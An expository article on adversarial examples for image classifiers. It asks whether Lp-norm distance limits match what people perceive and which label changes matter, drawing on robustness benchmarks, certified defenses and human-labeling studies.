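# Do mathematical limits on imperceptibility capture the adversarial attacks and defenses that matter?

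## Adversarial examples and the limits placed on them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has made or altered so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. In the textbook case, a program adds a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. People still see a panda, but an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories) labels it as something else. Researchers have built similar inputs for speech recognizers, malware detectors and machines that read ballots.

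Most of this research requires the attacker to keep the altered input close to the original, as measured by a simple formula. The usual reason is that people would not notice a small change, and many papers treat "small" and "imperceptible" as the same thing. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), for instance, defines adversarial perturbations as imperceptible changes and then expresses them mathematically as any change below a certain size.

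The term "adversarial example" does not require a small change to the input. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining the term for a 2013 paper and now prefers to define it as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. Goodfellow's own phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material", fits this definition because Goodfellow went looking for a setting that would fool the model.

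### What an attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because nobody can test a claim of robustness without one. An attacker with no restrictions could rewrite the model's parameters or swap the input image for a different one.

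Attackers have two main kinds of goals. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong answer, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one, such as "harmless" for a malicious program. Attackers' knowledge of the model varies more. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, which show how the output responds to slight changes in each input value. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and read the answers. Carlini and colleagues tell defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, a rule taken from cryptography. They also tell defenders to test against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. A new defense can defeat every older attack just by scrambling the gradients those attacks follow, leaving the model as easy to fool as before.

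That leaves what the attacker may change, which is where the distance limit comes in.

### Measuring the size of a change

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A color image of 224×224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, 150,528 values in all, on a scale here from 0 (black) to 1 (full intensity). Write x for the original list and δ for the list of changes. An Lp norm turns δ into a single size:

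$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With p = 2, this is the straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and the limiting case, the L∞ norm, is the largest change to any one value. L0, which is not strictly a norm, is the number of values changed. The distance limit, ε, is the largest change an evaluation allows, and the norm ball is the set of all inputs within ε of the original.

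An attacker might add 8/255 to every value in a picture. Ordinary image files store values in steps of 1/255, so each value rises by eight steps and the picture gets a little brighter. Every entry of δ is about 0.031, so L∞ is 0.031 and L2 is √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12.2. The attacker could instead add 8/255 to some values and subtract it from others, in a pattern computed from the model's gradients. Both norms ignore the sign of each change, so they stay the same as long as no value goes outside the allowed range. The attacker could also change only one patch of 16×16 pixels from black to white, which changes 768 values by 1 each.

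| Change to a 224×224 color image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even brightening by 8/255 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.031 |
| Patterned noise of ±8/255 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.031 |
| 16×16 patch from black to white | 768 | 27.7 | 1 |
| One pixel from black to white | 3 | 1.7 | 1 |

The patch is 32 times larger than the brightening under L∞, a little over twice as large under L2, and about 200 times smaller under L0. None of these measures accounts for where in the picture a change falls, what surrounds it, or whether neighboring values change together. An attacker can change every value slightly under an L∞ limit, or change a few values by any amount under an L0 limit.

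### From a curiosity to a training objective

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the attack as a search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label l from a classifier f:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = l, \;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Szegedy and colleagues could not solve this problem exactly, so they approximated the solution with a standard gradient-based optimizer. The resulting changes made AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, label a random selection of photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065, less than two steps of 1/255. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought a network's accuracy to zero, while random noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits still left it at 51%. So the direction of a change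 affects the network far more than its size does. Szegedy and colleagues reasoned that the changes should be small because a small change cannot turn one kind of object into another.

A year later came a different reason. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from the precision of image files. If a camera or file format throws away differences below 1/255, a sensible classifier should ignore them too, and the L∞ norm expresses exactly that condition. They also explained why such tiny shifts do harm. Take a linear model with n weights of average magnitude m, and move each input value by ε in the direction that its weight favors. The output moves by εmn. The L∞ size of the change is still only ε, however many inputs there are, so with 150,528 of them the small shifts add up to a large one. This led to the fast gradient sign method,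 which needs one gradient computation per image, where L is the model's loss (its numerical error on the correct label y):

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

But the experiments soon used perturbations too large for the precision argument to justify. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, roughly 64 steps of 1/255, which is more than any camera discards. They justified this value by arguing that the digits are nearly pure black and white and that people can still read them. That argument is about whether the label stays the same, not about sensor precision.

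The form that most later work uses comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They fixed a set S of allowed changes and put attack and defense into one formula, in which θ stands for the model's parameters and the average runs over the training data:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

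The attacker's problem is the inner part, finding the allowed change that raises the loss most. The defender's problem is the outer part, choosing parameters that keep even this worst loss low. Adversarial training is an attempt to solve both at once by training a model on attacked versions of its training examples. For the inner part, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and, if the result is outside S, moves it back to the nearest point of S. When S is an L∞ ball, moving back only requires cutting off each value of the change at ±ε.

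Their reason for the limit was a third one: for images, S (the set of allowed perturbations) should capture perceptual similarity. They used the L∞ ball as a natural first version and left better ones to future research.

### What robust accuracy and certificates report

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and limit. Ideally it would cover every change within the limit, but computing that is infeasible for networks of useful size, so evaluators run strong attacks and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that this gives only an upper bound, because a better attack might fool the model on more inputs.

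RobustBench, the field's main public ranking, runs four attacks in sequence under fixed limits: L∞ of 8/255 or L2 of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 (32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes), and L∞ of 4/255 on ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). On CIFAR-10, the L∞ limit lets an attacker change each of a picture's 3,072 values by up to 8/255. The L2 limit allows little more than 2/255 per value if the change is spread evenly, but it also lets an attacker change only one value and move it halfway across the scale.

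Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images has risen since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues reached 46%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% for the most robust model in the 8/255 ranking. That model scores 93.6% on unaltered images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary models.

A certificate is a stronger kind of statement: a proof that no change within a stated distance alters the model's answer on a given input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain one by adding random Gaussian noise to the input many times over and taking the answer the model gives most often. If that answer comes up with probability at least p_A and every other answer with probability at most p_B, it cannot change for any δ with an L2 size below

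$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. On the 224×224 image, an even brightening of that size shifts each value by less than half a step of 1/255, so little that an ordinary image file could not record it. In 2019 the method certified correct answers on 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5 and on 12% at a radius of 3.0, which is still only a quarter of the L2 size of the 8/255 brightening. (Because the probabilities come from sampling, the guarantee holds with very high probability and not with certainty.)

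Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the answer. It is a lower bound on the model's true robust accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for its models, and notes that accuracy under attack can never be lower than certified accuracy. The gap between them is the share of inputs that have been neither broken by an attack nor proved robust.

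Both numbers are computed without people and concern whether the model's answer stays the same inside the ball. A model can do well at that while drawing the line between categories somewhere people would not. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, but the design guarantees an average of about 50% because each image has one model on either side. A more informative test used 17 other robust models that had no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between one person and another.

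### Why the convention lasted

The first reason for these limits is that scoring a model on an altered image requires the correct label, and asking people for labels is slow. In a 2018 lecture, Goodfellow described the norm ball as a way around this, since researchers can copy the label from the nearby original and assume it still holds. He also called the whole arrangement a toy game, useful for basic research but irrelevant to most practical security.

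Second, results from different laboratories can be compared in one table if they use the same dataset, norm and ε. Bunzel found 186 adversarially trained models in the RobustBench rankings. However, the order depends on ε, so a ranking at 8/255 may not hold at other values. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied ε from the standard values, and nearly every defense changed place. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 defenses moved by at least five positions.

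Norms also make it easier to prove theorems, and theorists still start from them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with pictures that look identical to the human eye and, within a few lines, restates this as a small norm. Sometimes the method of proof determines the norm. Cohen and colleagues show that, without further assumptions about the model, Gaussian noise guarantees protection within an L2 ball and nowhere beyond it, so the shape of the guarantee comes from the noise rather than from human vision.

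Carlini and colleagues offer a more principled defense of the Lp threat model. They concede that it is "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats, but argue that a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too. Resisting these changes would then be necessary for real-world robustness, though not sufficient. This is plausible if the attacker can set every pixel, but less obvious if the attack has to pass through a printer or a camera, which may blur away the fine adjustments that a norm-bounded attack depends on.

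### Four sets of changes

The three founding papers gave three reasons for the same limit: changes within it leave the object the same, are too small for the sensor to record, and leave the pictures looking alike. The limit works best if all three reasons apply to the same changes and real attackers stay within it. It helps to distinguish four sets of changes to a given input.

A computer can quickly check whether a change lies within a norm ball. The set of changes that people do not notice is different and depends on who is looking, for how long, on what screen, and whether the original is there for comparison. Vision scientists mark the boundary of this set with the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person detects at a stated rate. For sound, models of hearing predict which sounds louder noises will hide.

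The set of changes that leave the true label intact is far larger than the set of changes people don't notice. For example, people would notice a white square on a panda's shoulder but would still label the image a panda. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines the larger set through an oracle, in practice a group of people who label the altered input. Comparing the model's answers with the oracle's labels also distinguishes two kinds of error. Robust accuracy counts sensitivity errors, where the model changes its answer although people see the same thing, but not invariance errors, where the model keeps its answer although people now see something else.

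The last set is what a real attacker can do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by the constraint they face. In the strictest case, nobody could tell the changed input from the original. Looser constraints require only that the change preserve the content, or that the input not look suspicious. In the loosest case, the attacker may submit any input.

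It is easy to find changes that are imperceptible but have a large Lp distance, or the reverse. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, gives the example of rotating a picture very slightly, which hardly anyone notices but which changes so many pixel values that the Lp distance is large. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses the common limit of 8/255 but reports that some of its altered images look different on close inspection, so it makes "no claim of invisibility". Changes with the same Lp distance can also differ in whether they alter what a picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, while random noise at the same distance left the bird perfectly recognizable.

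Researchers disagree about which set of images the ball should represent. Mądry and colleagues meant it to approximate images that look alike. Goodfellow calls that a common misconception and says ε should be as large as possible without changing the true label. Croce and colleagues likewise describe the standard values as ones at which the true label should not change. Goodfellow's argument for L∞ depends on this second reading. In MNIST, a 4 and a 9 can be only 2.83 apart in L2, while random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves a 4 by 4.8 and leaves it a 4. A change that keeps the label can therefore be larger in L2 than one that changes it. L∞ avoids this problem for these images, because the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart and the noise moves an image by at most 0.3. But this comparison covers only digits already in the dataset, and an attacker can draw new ones.

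Some attackers have reason to stay unnoticed. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who tampers with a ballot printer so that a blank bubble registers as a vote. Voters handle the ballot, so the marks have to be faint enough that nobody thinks the bubble is already filled in. Even here the norm is a rough guide. L2 and L∞ attacks did best on the digital files, but when Kamal and colleagues printed and scanned 144,000 altered bubbles, L1 (the sum of all the changes) or L2 attacks did best, depending on the model. There is dispute over how many other attackers face an observer like the voter.

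Do the changes inside the norm ball match the changes that people fail to notice? And does an attacker need to go unnoticed at all?

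## What can be proved about distance limits, and how the proofs fare against human labels

A distance limit is meant to allow only changes that preserve an input's true label, but it may allow some that alter the label and exclude many that don't. Tramèr and colleagues analyzed how this affects defenses. They write O for the labeling oracle, the people whose answers count as true labels, and let it return a "garbage" label, ⊥, for an input with no true label, such as a scribble nobody could read as a digit.

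### Two errors and a tradeoff

Take a model f, an input x that it labels correctly, and a second input x* within ε of x. The model makes an invariance error on x* if it keeps its answer while the true label changes to another real class:

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \quad O(x^*) \neq O(x), \quad O(x^*) \neq \bot, \quad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

Robust accuracy misses such errors because evaluators look only for changes in the model's answer, called sensitivity errors. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same five researchers, points out that a model can avoid every sensitivity error by returning the same answer for all inputs. Poor ordinary accuracy would reveal the problem in that model, but a model with nearly perfect accuracy can also keep its answer when it should change it.

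One example uses two spheres with a common center in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. The task is to identify which sphere a point lies on. The classifier computes a point's length from only 490 coordinates, yet it scores nearly 100% on test points. An attacker who starts on the outer sphere can shift enough of the point's length into the ten ignored coordinates that the classifier labels it "inner", even though it is still on the outer sphere. This is a sensitivity error. An attacker who starts on the inner sphere can add length in the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, and the classifier still labels it "inner". This is an invariance error. Both errors occur because the classifier ignores ten coordinates, and a test for only one kind of error will miss the other.

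A two-dimensional example shows the conflict between the two errors. Suppose the true label is the sign of x₁, so x₂ is irrelevant. The point (0.3, 0) is then labeled positive, and the nearest negative points lie just past x₁ = 0, at a distance of 0.3 under either L2 or L∞.

With a radius of 0.25, an evaluation passes both the correct rule and the rule "positive if x₁ > 0 and |x₂| < 0.35, otherwise negative", which gets (0.3, 0.4) wrong. The evaluation misses this error because the move from (0.3, 0) to (0.3, 0.4), though harmless, is longer than the radius. Raising the radius to 0.4 covers that move, but the ball then also includes (−0.1, 0), where the true label is negative. A model now passes only if it returns "positive" there, so the correct rule fails and any model that passes has an invariance error.

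In general, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different real label. If some harmless change is larger than ε*(x), no single radius works for that input. A smaller radius leaves harmless changes uncovered, and a larger one requires the model to ignore a real change of label. Tramèr and colleagues call this distance-oracle misalignment. A distance is aligned with the oracle only if, for every x, all inputs with the same label are closer to x than any input with a different label:

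$$O(x_1) = O(x) \neq O(x_2) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \mathrm{dist}(x, x_1) < \mathrm{dist}(x, x_2)$$

This condition is very demanding. In the toy case, even a distance that measures only the gap in x₁ fails it, because (5, 0) is 4.7 away from (0.3, 0) while (−0.1, 0) is 0.4 away.

The tradeoff also applies to one starting point at a time. If the test data included points at many values of x₂, each with its own ball of radius 0.25, the bad rule would fail at some of them, so the damage depends on which points the dataset leaves out.

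### What Lemma 4 proves

An aligned distance would remove the tradeoff, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier (Lemma 4).

Suppose someone has an aligned distance. Collect one correctly labeled example of each class, α₁ to α_C. To classify a new input q, find the nearest example and return its label. If the true label of q is y, then q and α_y share a label and no other example does, so alignment guarantees

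$$\mathrm{dist}(q, \alpha_y) < \mathrm{dist}(q, \alpha_c) \quad \text{for every } c \neq y$$

The nearest example therefore always has the right label, and ten examples are enough to classify every possible handwritten digit. Ordinary distances don't have this property. In the toy case, if the two examples are (1, 0) and (−0.2, 0), the point (0.3, 0) is 0.7 from the positive example and 0.5 from the negative one, so the method wrongly labels it negative.

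For the other direction, suppose f is a perfect classifier. Let the distance between two inputs be 0 if f gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. Every same-label pair is then closer than every different-label pair, so this distance is aligned.

The lemma doesn't rule out an accurate perceptual metric (a formula or network meant to predict how different two images seem to people), because the lemma is about labels and a perceptual metric doesn't need to track them. Two photographs of different pandas can look nothing alike, and a good perceptual metric should put them far apart. An aligned distance must put them closer together than the first photograph is to a copy of itself with a cat painted over the panda. The 0-or-1 distance from the proof puts all pandas at distance zero from each other, so it is useless for predicting what people would notice.

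With such a metric, a limit set at the threshold of what people notice should contain few or no invariance errors, because a change that nobody notices can hardly alter the label people give. It would still leave out every visible but harmless change. The lemma concerns perfect alignment, but a distance aligned for most inputs might be good enough, as imperfect classifiers often are.

### Digits that change inside a certified radius

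How much this matters depends on how often labels change within the limits researchers use. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST because it was the only dataset on which models resisted attacks of substantial size, and less robust models wouldn't show excess invariance. Jacobsen and colleagues add that MNIST should be the easiest case for norm-based defenses, since its pixels are nearly black and white and its classes are well separated.

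The researchers altered 100 test digits with a program and 50 by hand. For each of the 100, the program searched the training images of other classes for one close to the original, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. For the L∞ version, it then moved each pixel toward that image by at most ε. For the L0 version, it grouped the differing pixels into clusters and copied only the clusters needed to make the new digit. One of the researchers altered the other 50 in an image editor that enforced the limit.

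Forty people then labeled 100 digits each, half of which were untouched. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. Everyone gave the same answer on 98 out of 100 untouched images.

| Change to the digit | Made by | People's label changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| L0, about 26 of 784 pixels | Program | 55% |
| L∞ of 0.3 | Program | 21% |
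| L∞ of 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| L∞ of 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST model with a limit of 0.3, and even there about a fifth of the program's attempts produced a different digit. The gap between 37% and 88% at 0.4 suggests that the program was bad at finding these changes, so its figures are better read as minimums. Trouble at 0.4 was also predictable from the dataset alone, because the two closest images of different digits are less than 0.8 apart under L∞. The image halfway between them is therefore within 0.4 of both, and no model can give it both labels.

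Tramèr and colleagues then tested a certified model that Zhang and colleagues had published in 2019. For 87% of the test digits, its certificate guarantees that no L∞ change of up to 0.4 can alter the model's correct answer. On the program's 100 examples at that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with people on only 60% according to the paper's introduction, or 63% according to its results section. The second figure fits better with the 37% of labels that changed. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, even when the right answer changes, as it did on these images.

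On the L∞ 0.3 examples that had changed people's labels, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network never did. The program had produced only 21 such images, so the exact percentages mean little, but every defended model in the comparison matched people's labels less often than the undefended one, under both L0 and L∞. One of the defended models, Binary-ABS, had 60% robust accuracy at 0.4 but matched people's labels on only 8% of the changed digits.

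Jacobsen and colleagues show how a defense can produce this result. Suppose a model first rounds every pixel to black or white, with the cutoff at 0.5. This removes most small changes before they reach the network, so the model is very robust under L∞. But it may also turn a 1 and a 4 that people can easily tell apart into the same image.

A cautious choice of ε doesn't fully solve the problem, because training can make a model excessively invariant to changes larger than ε without making it robust to them. Tramèr and colleagues trained models at limits from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the limit rose. A model trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy against attacks of size 0.3, yet it made more invariance errors than an undefended model at 0.3 and above.

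A model can be insensitive to changes that alter an image's true label and still do well on test data, because the test data contain hardly any such cases. MNIST digits are centered and straightened, and some accidental features predict their labels within the dataset. For example, the number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, though presumably not in handwriting in general.

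Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the toy case. The true label is again the sign of x₁, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. The irrelevant feature x₂ is +1 or −1. In general it matches the label barely more often than chance, but in the cleaned-up dataset it matches, say, 99% of the time. A model that uses only x₂ then scores 99% on the dataset, and no change smaller than 1 can flip its answer. But changing x₁ by slightly more than 0.5 flips the true label. At ε = 0.99, the model therefore has 99% robust accuracy on the dataset, yet an attacker can make its answer differ from the oracle's on every input.

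If the problem is a lack of variety in the data, adding variety should help, and it did to some extent. Models trained on digits that an adversary had rotated and shifted agreed with people more often, but those trained against large L∞ changes still did worse than an undefended model.

### From digits to photographs

Tramèr and colleagues expected the same tradeoff to appear on photographs once defenses became strong enough. They had some evidence that small changes to a photograph could alter its correct label. Earlier work had shown that an L∞ change of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, which is an ImageNet class, and that 32/255 is enough to turn one CIFAR-10 class into another. But defenses for photographs were weak. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 model trained with Zhang and colleagues' method at 32.24% certified accuracy for a limit of 8/255, with only 44.73%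 accuracy on unaltered images.

By 2024 the best CIFAR-10 models were strong enough to check. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, wanted to know why robust accuracy on such a small dataset had stalled near 70%, and whether more computing power would fix it. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on as many as 100 million synthetic images and fitted the resulting loss with a formula of this form:

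$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they get. B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. With perfectly realistic images, the fitted formula gives a ceiling on robust accuracy near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to choose an efficient combination of model and dataset size and reached 73.71%, about three points above the previous record. That took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimated that reaching human level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

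A ceiling of 90% is strange if people can read all of the images, so Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked images that their best model had missed. Three team members and GPT-4 labeled each image and rated their confidence as high or low. Average accuracy was about 64% for the three people and 44% for GPT-4. Each person did at least 21% worse on the attacked images than on the originals, so the attacks had affected what people saw.

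The team counted an image as valid if two of the four labelers chose the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the model and most labelers chose the same "wrong" class. Some others showed nothing recognizable. The benchmark counts all 727 as errors by the model. Excluding them raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so the standard score understated this defense's robustness by almost six points.

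Three labelers from the research team are a small and unusual sample, and a different rule for validity would give a different number. But the drop was large for all three, and the exact count doesn't change the basic finding that an L∞ change of 8/255 can be enough to invalidate the label of a CIFAR-10 picture.

The score may also be too high in a way that this study couldn't detect. The attacks had failed to change the model's answer on the other 7,371 images, and the team assumed that people would label them all correctly. Nobody searched for changes to those images within 8/255 that would make people see something else, as Tramèr and colleagues had done with digits. If such a change exists and the model keeps its answer, the model makes an invariance error that the benchmark counts as a success.

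Adding the 7,371 images to those that people got right gives an average human score of 90.46%, close to the fitted ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues take this as support for the ceiling. The comparison is loose because the attacks were aimed at the model, and people might do worse on images designed to fool them.

### Where the CIFAR-10 record stands

The 73.71% is still the top score on RobustBench. The best entry from 2020 scored 65.87% and the best from 2023 scored 71.07%, so progress was already slow. All 98 models that Bunzel counted in this ranking date from 2018 to 2024.

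Bunzel's figure of 75.28% for the most robust model, MeanSparse, is its score under the standard attacks. MeanSparse is Bartoldson and colleagues' network with an added operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. A stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's, and RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports a higher number, 76.4%. Wang replaced the last layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which measured 74.1% in its original form, with one that compares an image's internal features to a typical example of each class. The typical examples depend partly on the other images being classified at the same time, and small changes to the input can shift them abruptly, which defeats ordinary gradient-based attacks. Wang designed a special attack protocol to address this, so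 the 76.4% isn't directly comparable with the ranking. Given what happened to MeanSparse, a two-point gain from an add-on that is hard to attack should probably carry little weight for now.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certified defenses from October, still cites Bartoldson and colleagues' 74% as the state of the art and repeats their estimate that closing the remaining gap would take 10³⁰ operations. So the record has hardly moved in over two years. Part of the shortfall from 100% comes from images that nobody should expect a model to get "right".

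### Inputs far outside the ball

All of these tests stay close to a real photograph or digit. A classifier also gives answers for the rest of input space, most of which looks like static to people. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how much of that space a network assigns to each class. For a class c, they consider the set of all images to which the network gives that label with more than 90% confidence:

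$$\{\, x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9 \,\}$$

To sample from this set, they start with an image of random noise and adjust it along the network's gradient until the confidence passes 90%. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples spread over. One of their two estimates is the participation ratio, where λ₁ to λ_D are the variances of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

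If all the samples lie on one line, d is 1. If they spread equally in every direction, d is D, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, with 94.78% ordinary accuracy and no robust accuracy, the estimate was about 3,060 dimensions. Real photographs of a single class had about 10, or about 20 by the second estimate. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential. Similarly, the ImageNet estimates were more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions for a standard network and about 20 for the photographs. They also tested CLIP, which matches images to text descriptions. The set of images that CLIP matched to a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

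This suggests a geometric reason for sensitivity errors. If the "cat" set fills nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog has some "cat" input close by. Salvatore and colleagues work this out for a simplified case in which the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid. For a random point x, the expected squared distance to the ellipsoid is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\; \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\Big\}^2$$

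where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6, the average squared gap between two random values from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10 the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional set to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

The formula predicts the right trend but doesn't explain attacks at the usual limit. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas an L∞ change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 picture has an L2 size of at most 1.74. In real networks, the measured distance from random noise to the class set fell toward zero as the dimension rose, a sharper drop than for the ellipsoid.

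Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had class sets with fewer dimensions, although they weren't trained for that. The sets in the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions. Samples from most of the sets looked like noise. A few samples resembled a horse, a dog or a deer, but only in the most robust networks and only for the classes with the fewest dimensions. So a defense can raise robust accuracy on the benchmark from 0% to over 70% while the network still confidently labels a vast range of images that mean nothing to people.

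The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. A correlation across 18 networks doesn't show that lowering the dimension would make a network robust, or that it is the only way to do so. The figures of 10 and 20 for the human side of the comparison are also too low. They come from photographs in a dataset, but people also recognize a horse in a sketch, in odd colors or under mild noise. The full set of images that people would call a horse must therefore have more dimensions, though it is hard to believe that it has close to 3,060.

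*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reached the same region of image space by reversing the usual attack. It required the change to be larger than a set L2 size and the model's correct answer to stay the same. On CIFAR-10, a standard network kept the original label with almost full confidence at an L2 size of 16, about nine times the largest L2 change the 8/255 limit allows. At that size, the images had become colored noise.

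In a pilot study, five people made 260 judgments. They recognized 85% of the unaltered pictures and 88% of those with changes of L2 size 2.5. At size 16, the largest tested, they recognized only 8% and mostly chose "cannot tell". Only 12 judgments were made at that size, so the 8% could easily be 0% or 25%, but recognition clearly fell sharply. The accuracy of a second, separately trained network dropped to 48.5% on the same images. Random noise of equal L2 size reduced its accuracy to 14.5%, so the attack preserved some of the original picture. People did about equally badly with both kinds of change.

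These images don't count as invariance errors under Tramèr and colleagues' definition, because people see no other class in them. The oracle labels them ⊥, meaning no class, which a classifier with ten possible outputs cannot return. This classifier could still have reported low confidence, but it didn't.

An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy classified every ruined image the same way as the original, just as the undefended network did. Detectors that look for low confidence flagged none of the images. A detector that measures how far an image's internal features are from those of normal images flagged all of them, but its detection rate fell to zero when Borji included that distance in the attack.

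## What viewers notice in altered images

The relabeling studies measured what people see in an altered picture, which does not show whether they notice the alteration. Vision scientists could measure whether people notice a change long before anyone worried about adversarial examples.

### How vision scientists measure detection

The basic measure of what viewers notice is the just noticeable difference. In a typical experiment to find it, a viewer sees two pictures and must pick the altered one. Guessing is right half the time, so researchers often set the threshold at 75% correct, though the exact figure is a convention because detection improves gradually as a change gets stronger. Viewers are made to choose because people differ in how readily they report a faint impression. If they could answer "I see nothing", a cautious viewer would seem less sensitive than a less cautious one with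 the same eyesight.

How easily viewers notice a change depends heavily on its pattern. To measure contrast sensitivity, experimenters show stripes of various widths and find the faintest contrast that viewers detect at each width. In good light, people are most sensitive at roughly 2 to 5 pairs of light and dark stripes per degree of visual angle (a thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees). Beyond 50 or 60 pairs per degree, they see an even gray. Noise that alternates from pixel to pixel can therefore be invisible on a phone but obvious once someone zooms in, although its Lp size is the same.

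The surroundings matter too. Grain that stands out against a clear sky can disappear in grass, because a busy texture hides changes of similar scale. Vision scientists call this masking. Color adds a further complication, since an equal step in red, green and blue does not look equally large. On a standard screen, green light contributes about ten times as much to perceived brightness as blue. Color scientists use coordinates such as CIELAB, which has one axis for lightness (L) and two for color (a and b), and measure the difference between two colors as

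$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L)^2 + (\Delta a)^2 + (\Delta b)^2}$$

A difference of around 2 is barely visible between two large patches side by side. The formula is less reliable for fine patterns, where people see differences in brightness much better than differences in color.

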